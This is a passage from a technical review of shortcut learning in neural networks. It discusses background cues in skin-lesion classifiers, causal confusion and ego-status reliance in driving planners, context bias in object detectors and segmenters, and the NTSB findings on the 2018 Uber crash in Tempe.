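The skin around a mole can also become a shortcut. If a dataset contains more melanomas on light skin than on dark skin, for example, a network may use the skin tone as a clue to the diagnosis. CAMEO, a research method from the University of New Brunswick, tries to break this link by repainting the background of the training images:

1. Train a classifier and make heatmaps of the pixels it relies on.
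2. Erase any signal in the top right of each heatmap, where rulers often appear in the training collection, and use the rest to estimate the outline of the mole.
3. Keep the mole and replace everything around it with textured synthetic skin, in tones from the six levels of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from very light to deeply pigmented skin.
4. Train a new classifier on the original and repainted images together.

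The ruler matters here mainly because it would spoil the outline. Attia and Mukherjee did not measure how much a ruler alone changes the diagnosis.

To measure the effect of the background, researchers placed each of 150 moles on six synthetic skin tones. The classifier's answer changed in 19.8% of cases with standard training on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, and in 5.4% with CAMEO. Accuracy on ordinary test images was about the same, at 0.848 and 0.836. Over five training runs, moving the moles to synthetic skin lowered the standard classifier's accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points, and CAMEO's by 2.1.

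Like the ink study, this test changes the surroundings and keeps the mole, but the image pairs are less exact. The estimated outlines overlap only moderately with those drawn by dermatologists, so repainting sometimes covers part of the mole or leaves some of the original skin. CAMEO also has an advantage in this test because its training images included synthetic backgrounds of the same kind.

Realistic skin tones were not necessary. A version with random backgrounds reached an accuracy of 0.816 on the repainted test images, compared with 0.810 for CAMEO, a difference well within chance. Attia and Mukherjee accept that the benefit comes from varying the background and not from the particular tones. But the background needs texture. An earlier version that filled it with a single flat colour reached only 0.564 on the repainted images.

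Steadier answers on synthetic skin did not lead to a clear improvement for real patients with dark skin. The researchers collected 100 such images from the ISIC Archive, half of them melanomas, and compared the classifiers' accuracy:

| Training | Ordinary test images | Real images of dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,998 images, mostly benign | 0.743 | 0.820 |
| 1,548 images, half of them melanomas | 0.848 | 0.640 |
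| The same 1,548 images plus repainted copies (CAMEO) | 0.836 | 0.660 |

CAMEO got two more images right than the standard classifier trained on the same originals, which is a negligible difference in a set of 100. On the 63 images that most resembled the training data, it did worse than that classifier, with an AUC of 0.676 compared with 0.796. The plain classifier trained on all the images had the highest accuracy on dark skin, although it was the weakest of the three on the ordinary test. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that its larger training set happened to cover a wider range of appearances.

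## Driving planners that copy their own motion

A network that drives a car affects its own next input. If it brakes late, the next camera image shows the obstacle closer. The car's recent behaviour can therefore become a misleading cue. This problem does not arise in the medical cases, because a network that reads X-rays has no influence on the next X-ray it receives.

Developers often train driving networks by imitation learning. They record what a good driver could observe and what the driver did at each moment. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict the driver's action from the observation. Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next, so someone who is braking now was probably braking a tenth of a second ago. Any input that reveals the previous action therefore predicts the current one very well in the recordings, even though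 the driver was reacting to the road.

### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two networks are trained on the same driving recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

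A made-up example shows why the recordings can't reveal this. Ten minutes of driving at ten frames per second gives 6,000 frames. Suppose the driver brakes 20 times, for three seconds each, and the light goes on and off one frame after the pedal. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then right on 99.3% of frames and wrong on only 40. But 20 of those 40 are the frames in which the driver starts to brake. On the road, a network that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the network presses the pedal.

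The brake light is on because the driver braked a moment earlier, and a pedestrian in the road is the cause of both that braking and the braking now. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) therefore treats the hazard as a hidden confounder in the strict sense of a common cause. The term "causal confusion" covers any case in which a cloned driver fails because it relies on a correlate, such as the light, as if it were the cause of the expert's actions.

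De Haan and colleagues used the two cars only as an illustration. Their experiment used five simulated tasks: a small car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. In one condition, they added the expert's previous action to the network's input, for example as a small number in the corner of the game screen. In the other, they left the screen unchanged or replaced the action with random noise. Both conditions used the same demonstrations and type of network.

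All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The scores of networks that were not given the previous action approached the expert's on the task itself as the number of demonstrations grew. Networks that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In the game Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the other networks but played worse.

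The researchers also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts the recorded actions, so lower is better.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
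| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with the history performed better on the recordings but worse on the road. The collision counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55, and a history input might also hurt driving for other reasons. The result is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't isolate that cause the way the Atari experiment does.

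### Finding the real causes by trying them

Recordings of the driver can't generally reveal what the driver was reacting to, but an intervention can. If somebody switched the brake light on by hand, the driver would not brake in response. de Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a training method:

1. Split the input into separate factors and train one network on many versions of it, each with a random selection of factors blanked out. With 14 factors, as in the hopping task, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible selections.
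2. Let the network perform the task with different selections and record the total reward for each run.
3. Keep the selection that the rewards favour.

This found the true causes within tens of runs on the hill and hopping tasks. In another version, the researchers asked the expert what to do in situations where the selections disagreed most. That worked on the same two tasks but not on the Atari games.

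The second step requires letting bad planners drive, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road. The method also depends on splitting camera images into meaningful factors, and the researchers tested it only in simple settings where they had added the misleading cue themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a narrower method, which assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading cue. This allows training on recordings alone, but it helps only with a cue the developers already know about.

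### A stopped car that stays stopped

A car waiting at a red light has a speed of zero, and its driver isn't pressing the accelerator. Recordings contain many such moments and very few in which the driver sets off. A network that receives the car's speed can therefore learn that a stopped car should stay stopped. Codevilla, López and colleagues call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019).

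They trained networks on recordings of a program that drives well in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each network received one camera image, the current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". The researchers then let the networks drive set routes and counted a drive as successful if the car arrived in time without a collision. These are the results in a town without traffic:

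| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of training data | Success, 100 hours | Timed out, 10 hours | Timed out, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

In the new town with new weather, training on ten times as much data cut the success rate by more than a third, almost entirely because more cars failed to arrive in time. These timeouts include both slow cars and cars that stopped and never moved again. Codevilla and colleagues found that the share of cars that had stood still, with the accelerator unused, for at least the last eight seconds also rose with the amount of data. Their explanation is that extra hours of ordinary driving add many more examples of waiting but few new kinds of situation. In the new town with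 familiar weather, however, timeouts fell with more data.

A driving network needs to know its speed, so that input can't be removed the way a ruler beside a mole can be cropped out of a photo. Without it, the network couldn't tell from a single image whether the car is moving, or whether to speed up or slow down. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and also trained the network to estimate speed from the image. This pushes the image-processing layers to pick up visible clues to the right speed, such as a traffic light or a clear road ahead. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% without traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

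### Planning a path without looking at the road

Many current systems output a path instead of pedal and steering commands. An end-to-end planner is a network that turns camera images into the car's planned positions over the next few seconds. Researchers commonly test such planners on nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 short scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. They measure how far the planned path is from the one the human driver took.

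*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning network that received no information about the car's surroundings. The team, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave it only 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The team called the network an "impractical toy", yet its planned positions were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. Its collision rate was higher, at 0.19% compared with 0.14%, but the difference is two or three cases out of 4,819.

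The command also leaked information about the path the network had to predict. The researchers followed common practice and set it to "turn left" or "turn right" if the recorded car ended up more than 2 metres to that side within the next three seconds.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison more strictly. They removed the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. Their network, Ego-MLP, used only the command and the car's ego status (its velocity, acceleration and rotation). They also retrained UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners, without ego status, and added to the comparison a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. They introduced a new measure of how often a planned path hit the edge of the road.

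| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Average distance from human path | Collisions | Road-edge collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

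On the two usual measures, Ego-MLP matched the best camera-based planners, which did well only when they also had ego status. Driving straight ahead beat both camera-only planners on the distance measure. One reason is that the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and keeping the current speed and direction is usually right in those cases.

Even without ego status, UniAD hit the road edge less often than Ego-MLP, so its cameras did contribute something that the distance measure did not capture. But VAD without ego status did worse than Ego-MLP on the road-edge measure too.

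These scores show that a planner can do well on ego status alone, but not that a planner with cameras ignores them. Li and colleagues tested this on VAD. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its planned paths remained largely the same. When they changed the speed input, the paths changed greatly. Their most striking case, a speed of 100 metres per second, is much weaker evidence than the blank-image test, because no car in the data drives at 360 km/h and a strange output is to be expected.

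### Why a recorded path is a weak test

All the nuScenes scores above come from open-loop tests, in which a program replays a recording and compares the path the planner proposes at each moment with the recorded path. The car never follows the proposed path. If a child runs into the road and the human driver brakes, the next frame's ego status already shows the car slowing down. The planner can continue that deceleration and score well without detecting the child.

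In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, usually in a simulator, so its speed at each moment results from its own earlier decisions. If it didn't react to the child, the ego status will contain no cue to brake. An open-loop test therefore has the same weakness as an internal test of a medical classifier. Closed-loop tests have their own weakness, because simulated images and road users differ from real ones.

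*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing, arguing that the problem is the choice of test scenes and measures, and that open-loop tests are fast enough to be useful during development. Test scenes with more turns and a road-edge measure would make the blind planners look worse. But even a varied recording contains the human driver's reactions, so better scenes alone can't show whether a planner would have reacted on its own.

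### An audit based on physical plausibility

*CADET* by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) presents a way to check whether a finished planner depends on irrelevant objects, without retraining it. All four authors work at the Chinese carmaker Geely's Central Research Institute. The real planner they audited, SparseDrive, comes from another group, but the benchmark and the main measures are their own.

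Planners such as SparseDrive represent each detected road user as a list of numbers. CADET removes one object's numbers, runs the planning step again and measures how far the planned path moves. It then divides this change by the largest change caused by removing any single object in the scene. The result, I, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the planner relies on that object relative to the others.

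The second ingredient is an estimate of how plausibly the object could affect the car:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence in the object, π is the overlap between the object's expected movement and the car's path, and τ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer in time. The weight ω is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The audit score is then:

score = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

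The last factor raises the score if the planner's reliance on an object varies between environments, such as sun and rain. σ measures that variation and λ sets its weight. This factor has no effect when CADET examines single frames, as in the results below. If ρ is 0.6 or more, CADET sets the score to zero so that it never flags an object that could clearly matter. Otherwise, it flags any object with a score above 0.5.

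To test the score, Guo and colleagues generated 400 simple scenes and wrote a mock planner with two deliberate faults. It brakes for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. The first two columns of numbers are published averages, and the last is calculated from them using the formula.

| Object | Reliance I | Plausibility ρ | I × (1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17, set to 0 |
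| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13, set to 0 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79, flagged |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The billboard average is low because it includes rain and night, when the planner ignores billboards. Across all scenes, 95% of the objects CADET flagged were real faults, and it found 89% of the faults, for an F1 score of 0.92. Flagging every object with a large influence came second, with an F1 of 0.50. Flagging every physically implausible object scored 0.31, and testing for reliance that varied with the weather scored 0.14.

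The gap between 0.92 and 0.50 is less impressive than it looks. The researchers defined a fault as reliance on an object that can't matter, and most of their planted objects stand still beside the road, where ρ marks them as implausible. The runner-up measures reliance alone, so it also flags every vehicle the planner is right to avoid. The benchmark shows that the two components work together as intended, but not that they would find other kinds of fault. When the mock planner relied only weakly on the planted objects, CADET's F1 fell to 0.61.

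### Results on SparseDrive

The researchers then audited SparseDrive on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected road users. Removing a physically relevant road user changed the plan by an average of 0.046 on a relative scale, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. SparseDrive therefore relied on relevant road users about nine times as much as on irrelevant ones.

Guo and colleagues also report that the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical relevant one. This compares the largest effect among irrelevant road users with the mean effect among relevant ones. Each frame has about 50 road users, and the largest of dozens of small, noisy effects will be well above their average even if the planner has no particular fault.

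The score has a similar weakness. Because I is relative to the largest effect in the scene, the most influential road user always has an I of 1. If its ρ is below 0.2, its score is at least 0.8 and CADET flags it, even if removing it barely moves the path.

When the researchers removed the flagged road users, SparseDrive's average distance from the human path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0 to 0.08%. They conclude that the distance measure can't detect a change in what the planner relies on. But these figures would also fit a planner that had lost a little useful information. The evidence of an improvement is a rise from 0.887 to 0.896 in a stability measure that uses ρ to decide which objects shouldn't matter. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure overstates the benefit. On their artificial scenes, deleting every object with a low ρ earned a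 perfect 1.00 by construction.

### Can data separate a cause from a constant companion?

CADET argues that training statistics alone can't separate a cause from a correlate that is present in every environment, so it uses physics. The argument is certainly true of a perfect correlation, such as the one between source and diagnosis in some COVID-19 datasets. If hazards and mailboxes always appear together in the recordings, no amount of similar data will show which of them drivers brake for.

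But a correlation can be the same in every environment without being perfect. Suppose that in sun, rain and darkness alike, a mailbox appears in 80 of 100 scenes with a hazard and in 20 of 100 scenes without one. Drivers brake for every hazard and only for hazards. A mailbox goes with braking 80% of the time in all three conditions, so comparing environments doesn't reveal a problem. But the 20 scenes with a mailbox and no hazard show that drivers don't brake for mailboxes. The data are enough to separate the two if they include the hazard. If the hazard was outside the camera's view, the mailbox remains the best available predictor, and only an intervention or outside knowledge can correct the mistake.

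The premise is therefore right for perfect correlations and for causes that nobody recorded, and too strong for the rest. The outside knowledge in CADET is also only as good as its formula, which can go wrong in several ways:

- A pedestrian who stands still at the kerb has almost no overlap with the car's path and no predicted collision. Both π and τ are then close to zero, so ρ is too, whatever the extra weight for pedestrians. CADET could flag a planner's sensible caution as a fault, and its repair would delete the pedestrian from the plan.
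- A detector may be unsure about a person at night. With a confidence of 0.3 and a class weight of 1, ρ can't exceed 0.3 even if the person is directly ahead.
- The audit never flags an object with a high ρ. A planner that follows the car in front through a red light would pass.
- SparseDrive's ego status stays fixed while CADET removes other road users one at a time, and the researchers reset the planner's memory for every frame. The best-documented shortcut in driving is therefore outside the audit.

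### Retraining the planner instead

Other researchers try to prevent these known shortcuts during training. According to Guo and colleagues, some of the training examples for the planners PlanTF and PLUTO hide the ego status or leave out the car in front, so that the network can't depend on them.

*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) targets cues that nobody has labelled. In one of the paper's examples, a planner learns to slow down at every junction because other cars often brake there. It might then brake at an empty junction, or react too late to a car braking elsewhere. The method runs an existing VAD planner over the training data, collects its internal representations of objects, lanes and road users, and clusters them. Each cluster's centre represents a typical driving context. The researchers then train a new planner from scratch, with added modules that estimate how much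 of each representation the context alone would predict and subtract that part. This approximates backdoor adjustment, a causal inference method for removing the influence of a common cause.

*CausalVAD* reports leading accuracy and safety on nuScenes and better resistance to biased and noisy data. The evaluation also includes Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, which matters because nuScenes scores prove little. But a cluster may not match a real confounder. The clusters come from a planner that may already have learned the shortcut, and a context that never varies in the data can't form its own cluster. Tang and colleagues give reliance on past speed and acceleration as a leading example of causal confusion, but their clusters cover objects, lanes and other road users, not ego status.

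CausalVAD changes what a planner learns, but a certifier can't use it to find out what the planner still relies on. CADET can examine a planner already in use, but only for the faults its formula can detect.

### Driving models that explain their decisions

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. These models can describe the scene and give reasons before choosing an action. Several groups have trained driving models to include counterfactual reasoning, such as "if the van had not pulled out, there would have been no accident", and reported better driving.

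Oh and Lee (2026) examined whether such reasoning makes a model respond to the real cause of danger in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*. They trained five small open models on videos of accidents and normal driving to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping their speed. They trained each model once with a counterfactual step before the decision and once without.

The reasoning step mostly made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's share of correct answers rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on videos where the car should have stopped, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on videos where it should have kept its speed. Further training with rewards for correct answers didn't remove this shift.

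To find out what the decisions depended on, the researchers masked parts of the video before the collision and counted how often the decision changed.

| Model | Counterfactual step | Cause of accident masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| InternVL2-2B | No | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
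| InternVL2-2B | Yes | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |

People who took the same test changed their decisions mainly when the researchers masked the cause of the accident. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decisions at almost the same rate regardless of what was masked. InternVL2-2B was slightly more selective, and the reasoning step increased this selectivity only marginally. Masking only the background changed between 38.5% and 51.9% of the models' decisions. This also suggests that the models are unstable or react to the masking itself, which would make the test less able to detect any real understanding.

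Oh and Lee conclude that the reasoning acts as a shortcut in language, changing which action the model prefers without tying that action to the images. They could not identify the exact verbal cue. To test whether the model was simply reacting to words about danger, they inserted text into videos of normal driving. With the reasoning step, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly stopped or slowed down in 69% of these videos without added text, 72% with text about hazards and 79% with harmless text. Alarming words therefore can't be the whole explanation. Oh and Lee caution that their results may not apply to closed models or to models built specifically for driving.

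The extra caution may improve a model's score on recorded paths. Oh and Lee also compared planners trained with and without counterfactual examples from OmniDrive, an existing driving dataset. In 2,286 cases where the human driver moved at least 0.3 metres sideways, the planner trained without the examples did so 17.9% of the time and the planner trained with them 6.0%. Most recorded paths in nuScenes are nearly straight, so a planner that steers less can still have a low average error.

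## Background cues in road-scene recognition

Most planners depend on other networks, or other parts of the same network, to recognise what is around the car. A detector draws a box around each object and labels it. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class such as "road", "sidewalk" or "car". Either can recognise something partly by its surroundings, for example a pedestrian by the sidewalk underneath or a sidewalk by the cars parked beside it.

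Image networks mix neighbouring pixels at every stage, so the numbers that represent a pedestrian deep inside the network partly reflect the ground and buildings nearby. If nearly every pedestrian in the training images stands on a sidewalk, the sidewalk is a useful clue, just as water is for recognizing waterbirds. Tang and colleagues give two other pairs that could mislead a driving system: pedestrians and strollers, and traffic lights and crosswalks.

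Researchers measure this reliance by changing either the object or its surroundings and comparing the network's outputs. They can erase an object, replace the background, or put an object where it rarely appears.

### Erasing cars to test the sidewalk

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested UperNet, a segmentation network, on ADE20k, a collection of everyday scenes with 140 labelled categories. They erased one kind of object at a time and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible texture (inpainting). They did not erase objects that covered 30% or more of the image, because the fill would have been poor.

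They scored each class by its intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. The effect of removing object r on class c is then:

effect = images where the IoU of c changes by at least a set threshold / images that contain both c and r

Erasing the cars affected the network's labelling of the road in 21% of images and of the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of the road as sidewalk once the car was gone. These percentages include images where the labelling improved, so they measure how sensitive the network was to the cars' removal rather than how often it did worse.

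The inpainted patch might also have confused the network. Shetty and colleagues argue against this because most removals had little effect on most classes, whereas a general problem with inpainting would have shown up across removals and classes. That argument is weaker for cars because they stand on the road, where a bad fill changes the road surface.

Their second comparison avoids the problem by using 407 unedited images, 258 with cars and 149 without. It also includes a version of UperNet that they trained on extra images with objects removed. The figures are IoUs.

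| Network | Road, with cars | Road, no cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Training with objects removed | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The standard network did much worse on streets without cars, especially at labelling sidewalks. But such streets may differ in other ways, such as their surface or the lack of a clear kerb. Results from the retrained network suggest that they do, since most of the gap between streets with and without cars remained even though erasing cars affected its road labels in only 9% of images and its sidewalk labels in 14%.

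### Putting road users on other backgrounds

In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) used Cityscapes and KITTI, which, unlike ADE20k, are driving datasets. They cut out the cars, people and other road users along their labelled outlines and blended them into random photographs from a collection of 20,000 backgrounds.

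The scores below are mAP50, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. All the detectors were trained on Cityscapes. ALDI++ is a training method for adapting a detector to new conditions, used here with a ResNet-50 network.

| Detector | Cityscapes | Cityscapes objects, random backgrounds | KITTI | KITTI objects, random backgrounds |
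|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.4 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 31.3 |
| ALDI++ | 70.1 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 31.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.9 | 9.2 | 24.8 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-50 with mask pooling | 73.6 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 45.2 |

The road users looked the same, but the ordinary detectors scored 28% to 77% lower than on Cityscapes. Some of that drop may come from the blended edges, or from backgrounds that are more confusing than a street. Cars don't encounter cyclists in front of random photographs, so the size of the drop is not an estimate of failures on the road.

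The last row is for mask pooling, which attempts to separate objects from their surroundings inside the network. Ordinary pooling summarises a small patch of values as one number, whether they come from the object or the background. Mask pooling averages only the values from whichever of the two fills more of each 3 × 3 patch. However, it needs the correct outline of every object, even during the test, which gives the detector much of the answer. With outlines about 10% too large, the Cityscapes score fell from 73.6 to 65.6, no better than the ordinary ResNet-50. The method is useful for studying the problem, but a car on the road would not have these outlines.

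Newer detectors have the same weakness. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors, including the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Moving single objects onto other natural backgrounds increased the number of missed objects by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector.

Faster R-CNN, the oldest of the five, had the largest rise in misses but kept about 89% of its average precision, the usual summary score. It also produced 42% fewer false alarms, which helped keep that score up despite the additional misses. A safety case based only on average precision would understate the rise in misses.

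Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only part of the loss, because in most of the new failures the detectors had not proposed a well-placed box at any confidence level. On the least typical backgrounds, the share of objects with at least one well-placed box fell by 22.5%, while the detectors' confidence in the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%.

To define a typical background, Zlotnikov and colleagues used normalised pointwise mutual information:

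NPMI = log [P(o, s) / (P(o) × P(s))] / −log P(o, s)

P(o, s) is how often object o and scene s occur together, and P(o) and P(s) are how often each occurs overall. The score is 0 if the object and scene occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. Pizza scores +0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

To check their result on unedited photographs, they used the same measure to sort 36,335 objects into five equal groups. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical group than in the middle one. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the most typical group, so a familiar setting doesn't always help. Pasted edges can't explain this pattern because the photographs were unedited, but objects in unusual settings may also be smaller or more hidden.

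The way an experimenter fills an erased area can also change the result. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects from driving scenes with photorealistic inpainting, because a black or blurred patch is unlike anything in the training data. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), which studies image search, found that blurring the background made two of the strongest networks look 9 to 12 percentage points less dependent on it than a plain grey fill did. Scrambling the pixels removed that advantage, which suggests the blur had left some of the background recognisable.

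### Placing objects in the road

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test by inpainting unexpected objects into real street images. They tested open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt describes. The best of these, Grounding DINO, missed 25 of 179 real objects (14%) and 582 of 3,539 generated ones (16%) when given the prompt "object".

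The misses were concentrated in the same few scenes regardless of which object the researchers generated there, and most scenes had none. Mütze and colleagues conclude that an object's location matters more than its type. This is consistent with reliance on the surroundings, but location also determines an object's distance, lighting and contrast with the road. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal, and with "something on the street", Grounding DINO missed 79 of the 179 real objects.

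Other evidence is more reassuring. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted computer-rendered pedestrians and stationary cars directly into the path of a recorded car. The off-the-shelf detector D-FINE-X found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images, although driving planners reacted weakly to the edited scenes. However, the detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested included a smaller version of D-FINE, whose misses rose by 152% on new backgrounds.

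The two results are compatible. Theodoridis and colleagues put each object where the car would arrive within two seconds at speeds of up to 40 km/h, so at most about 22 metres ahead. A person that close fills much of the image, and a street is a familiar place for a pedestrian, even in the middle of the lane. So the detector doesn't seem to need a crosswalk or sidewalk to recognise a person nearby. The experiment provides little evidence about distant or half-hidden people.

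### When context helps, and how to tell

Surroundings are most useful for recognising distant and half-hidden objects. A few dark pixels on a sidewalk are more likely to be a person than the same pixels on a rooftop, and people also use such cues to recognise objects in blurry images. Shetty and colleagues found that erasing a plant affected the labelling of its pot in 50% of cases, often because the network relabelled the pot as "trash can". They consider this harmless, since an empty pot looks like a trash can.

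Discouraging a network from using context can also worsen its performance. In a smaller experiment with only cars, roads and sidewalks, training with objects removed lowered the average IoU from 0.797 to 0.754 on images that contained at least two of the three. On images with only one, it barely changed, from 0.670 to 0.675.

Reliance on context is therefore a fault only where the link between object and surroundings fails in use. A test for a driving system could separate the two cases in four steps:

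1. Group the test objects by how visible they are, using their size in the image and how much of them is hidden.
2. Run the detector on three versions of each image: the original, one with the surroundings replaced, and one with only the object erased. As a control, erase a patch of the same size elsewhere.
3. Compare the results within each group. If new surroundings affect only the barely visible objects, the detector is using context where it needs to. If it misses a person in plain view, or reports one after the person has been erased, it relies on context too much.
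4. Find unedited recordings in which the link is broken, such as pedestrians between crossings or streets without parked cars. Measure the errors there, and count how often such scenes occur where the system will operate.

The second step extends a comparison that Shetty and colleagues made with a classifier on COCO. In one image, its score for "keyboard" was 4.67 when they erased the keyboard and left the monitors, but 1.99 when they erased the monitors and left the keyboard. The "mouse" classifier made this kind of error in more than 90% of cases, despite an average precision of 0.88 on ordinary images.

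The fourth step determines whether reducing the reliance is worthwhile. In the sidewalk results above, training with objects removed cost 0.02 on streets with cars and gained 0.06 on streets without them. If q is the share of streets without cars, and the IoU behaves roughly like an average over images, the change pays off when:

0.06 × q > 0.02 × (1 − q)

This is true when q is above 25%. For the road class, the retrained network was at least as good in both cases, so the choice doesn't depend on q. For pedestrians, an average isn't enough, just as it wasn't for patients with an untreated pneumothorax. A developer should separately report the miss rate for people who cross the road away from crossings.

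### The 2018 collision in Tempe

All of these experiments used research models or publicly available detectors. Some of the researchers work for the car-industry suppliers Aptiv and Valeo, but none of the studies tested the recognition software of a car on sale or a robotaxi in service. The studies show that current types of network can depend on background cues, but they do not measure how often this happens in deployed vehicles.

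Crash investigations offer a rare view of the software in a vehicle on public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, shortened here:

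| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's path |

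The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

The system predicted road users' paths partly from a goal assigned to each type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the system neither classified her correctly nor predicted her path because the "system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

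The NTSB described the missing goal and the discarded history in the Uber crash as design choices. It did not trace the wrong classifications to a correlation in training data, so its account doesn't support citing the crash as a case of a network that had learned to expect pedestrians only at crosswalks. The probable cause it named was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

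The distinction matters to a certifier because engineers can find a designed assumption in the specification and change it directly. After the crash, Uber altered the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. If a network had learned a similar assumption from its data, there would be no rule to read or rewrite, and the developer would have to discover the problem through tests like those above.

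## Causal graphs of how bias enters training data

Hospital markers, chest drains and rulers can all help a network predict a diagnosis, but each is linked to disease for a different reason. If a marker predicts pneumonia only because one hospital has sicker patients, comparing patients within each hospital removes the link. The same comparison doesn't remove the link between chest drains and collapsed lungs, because the drain is there to treat the collapsed lung.

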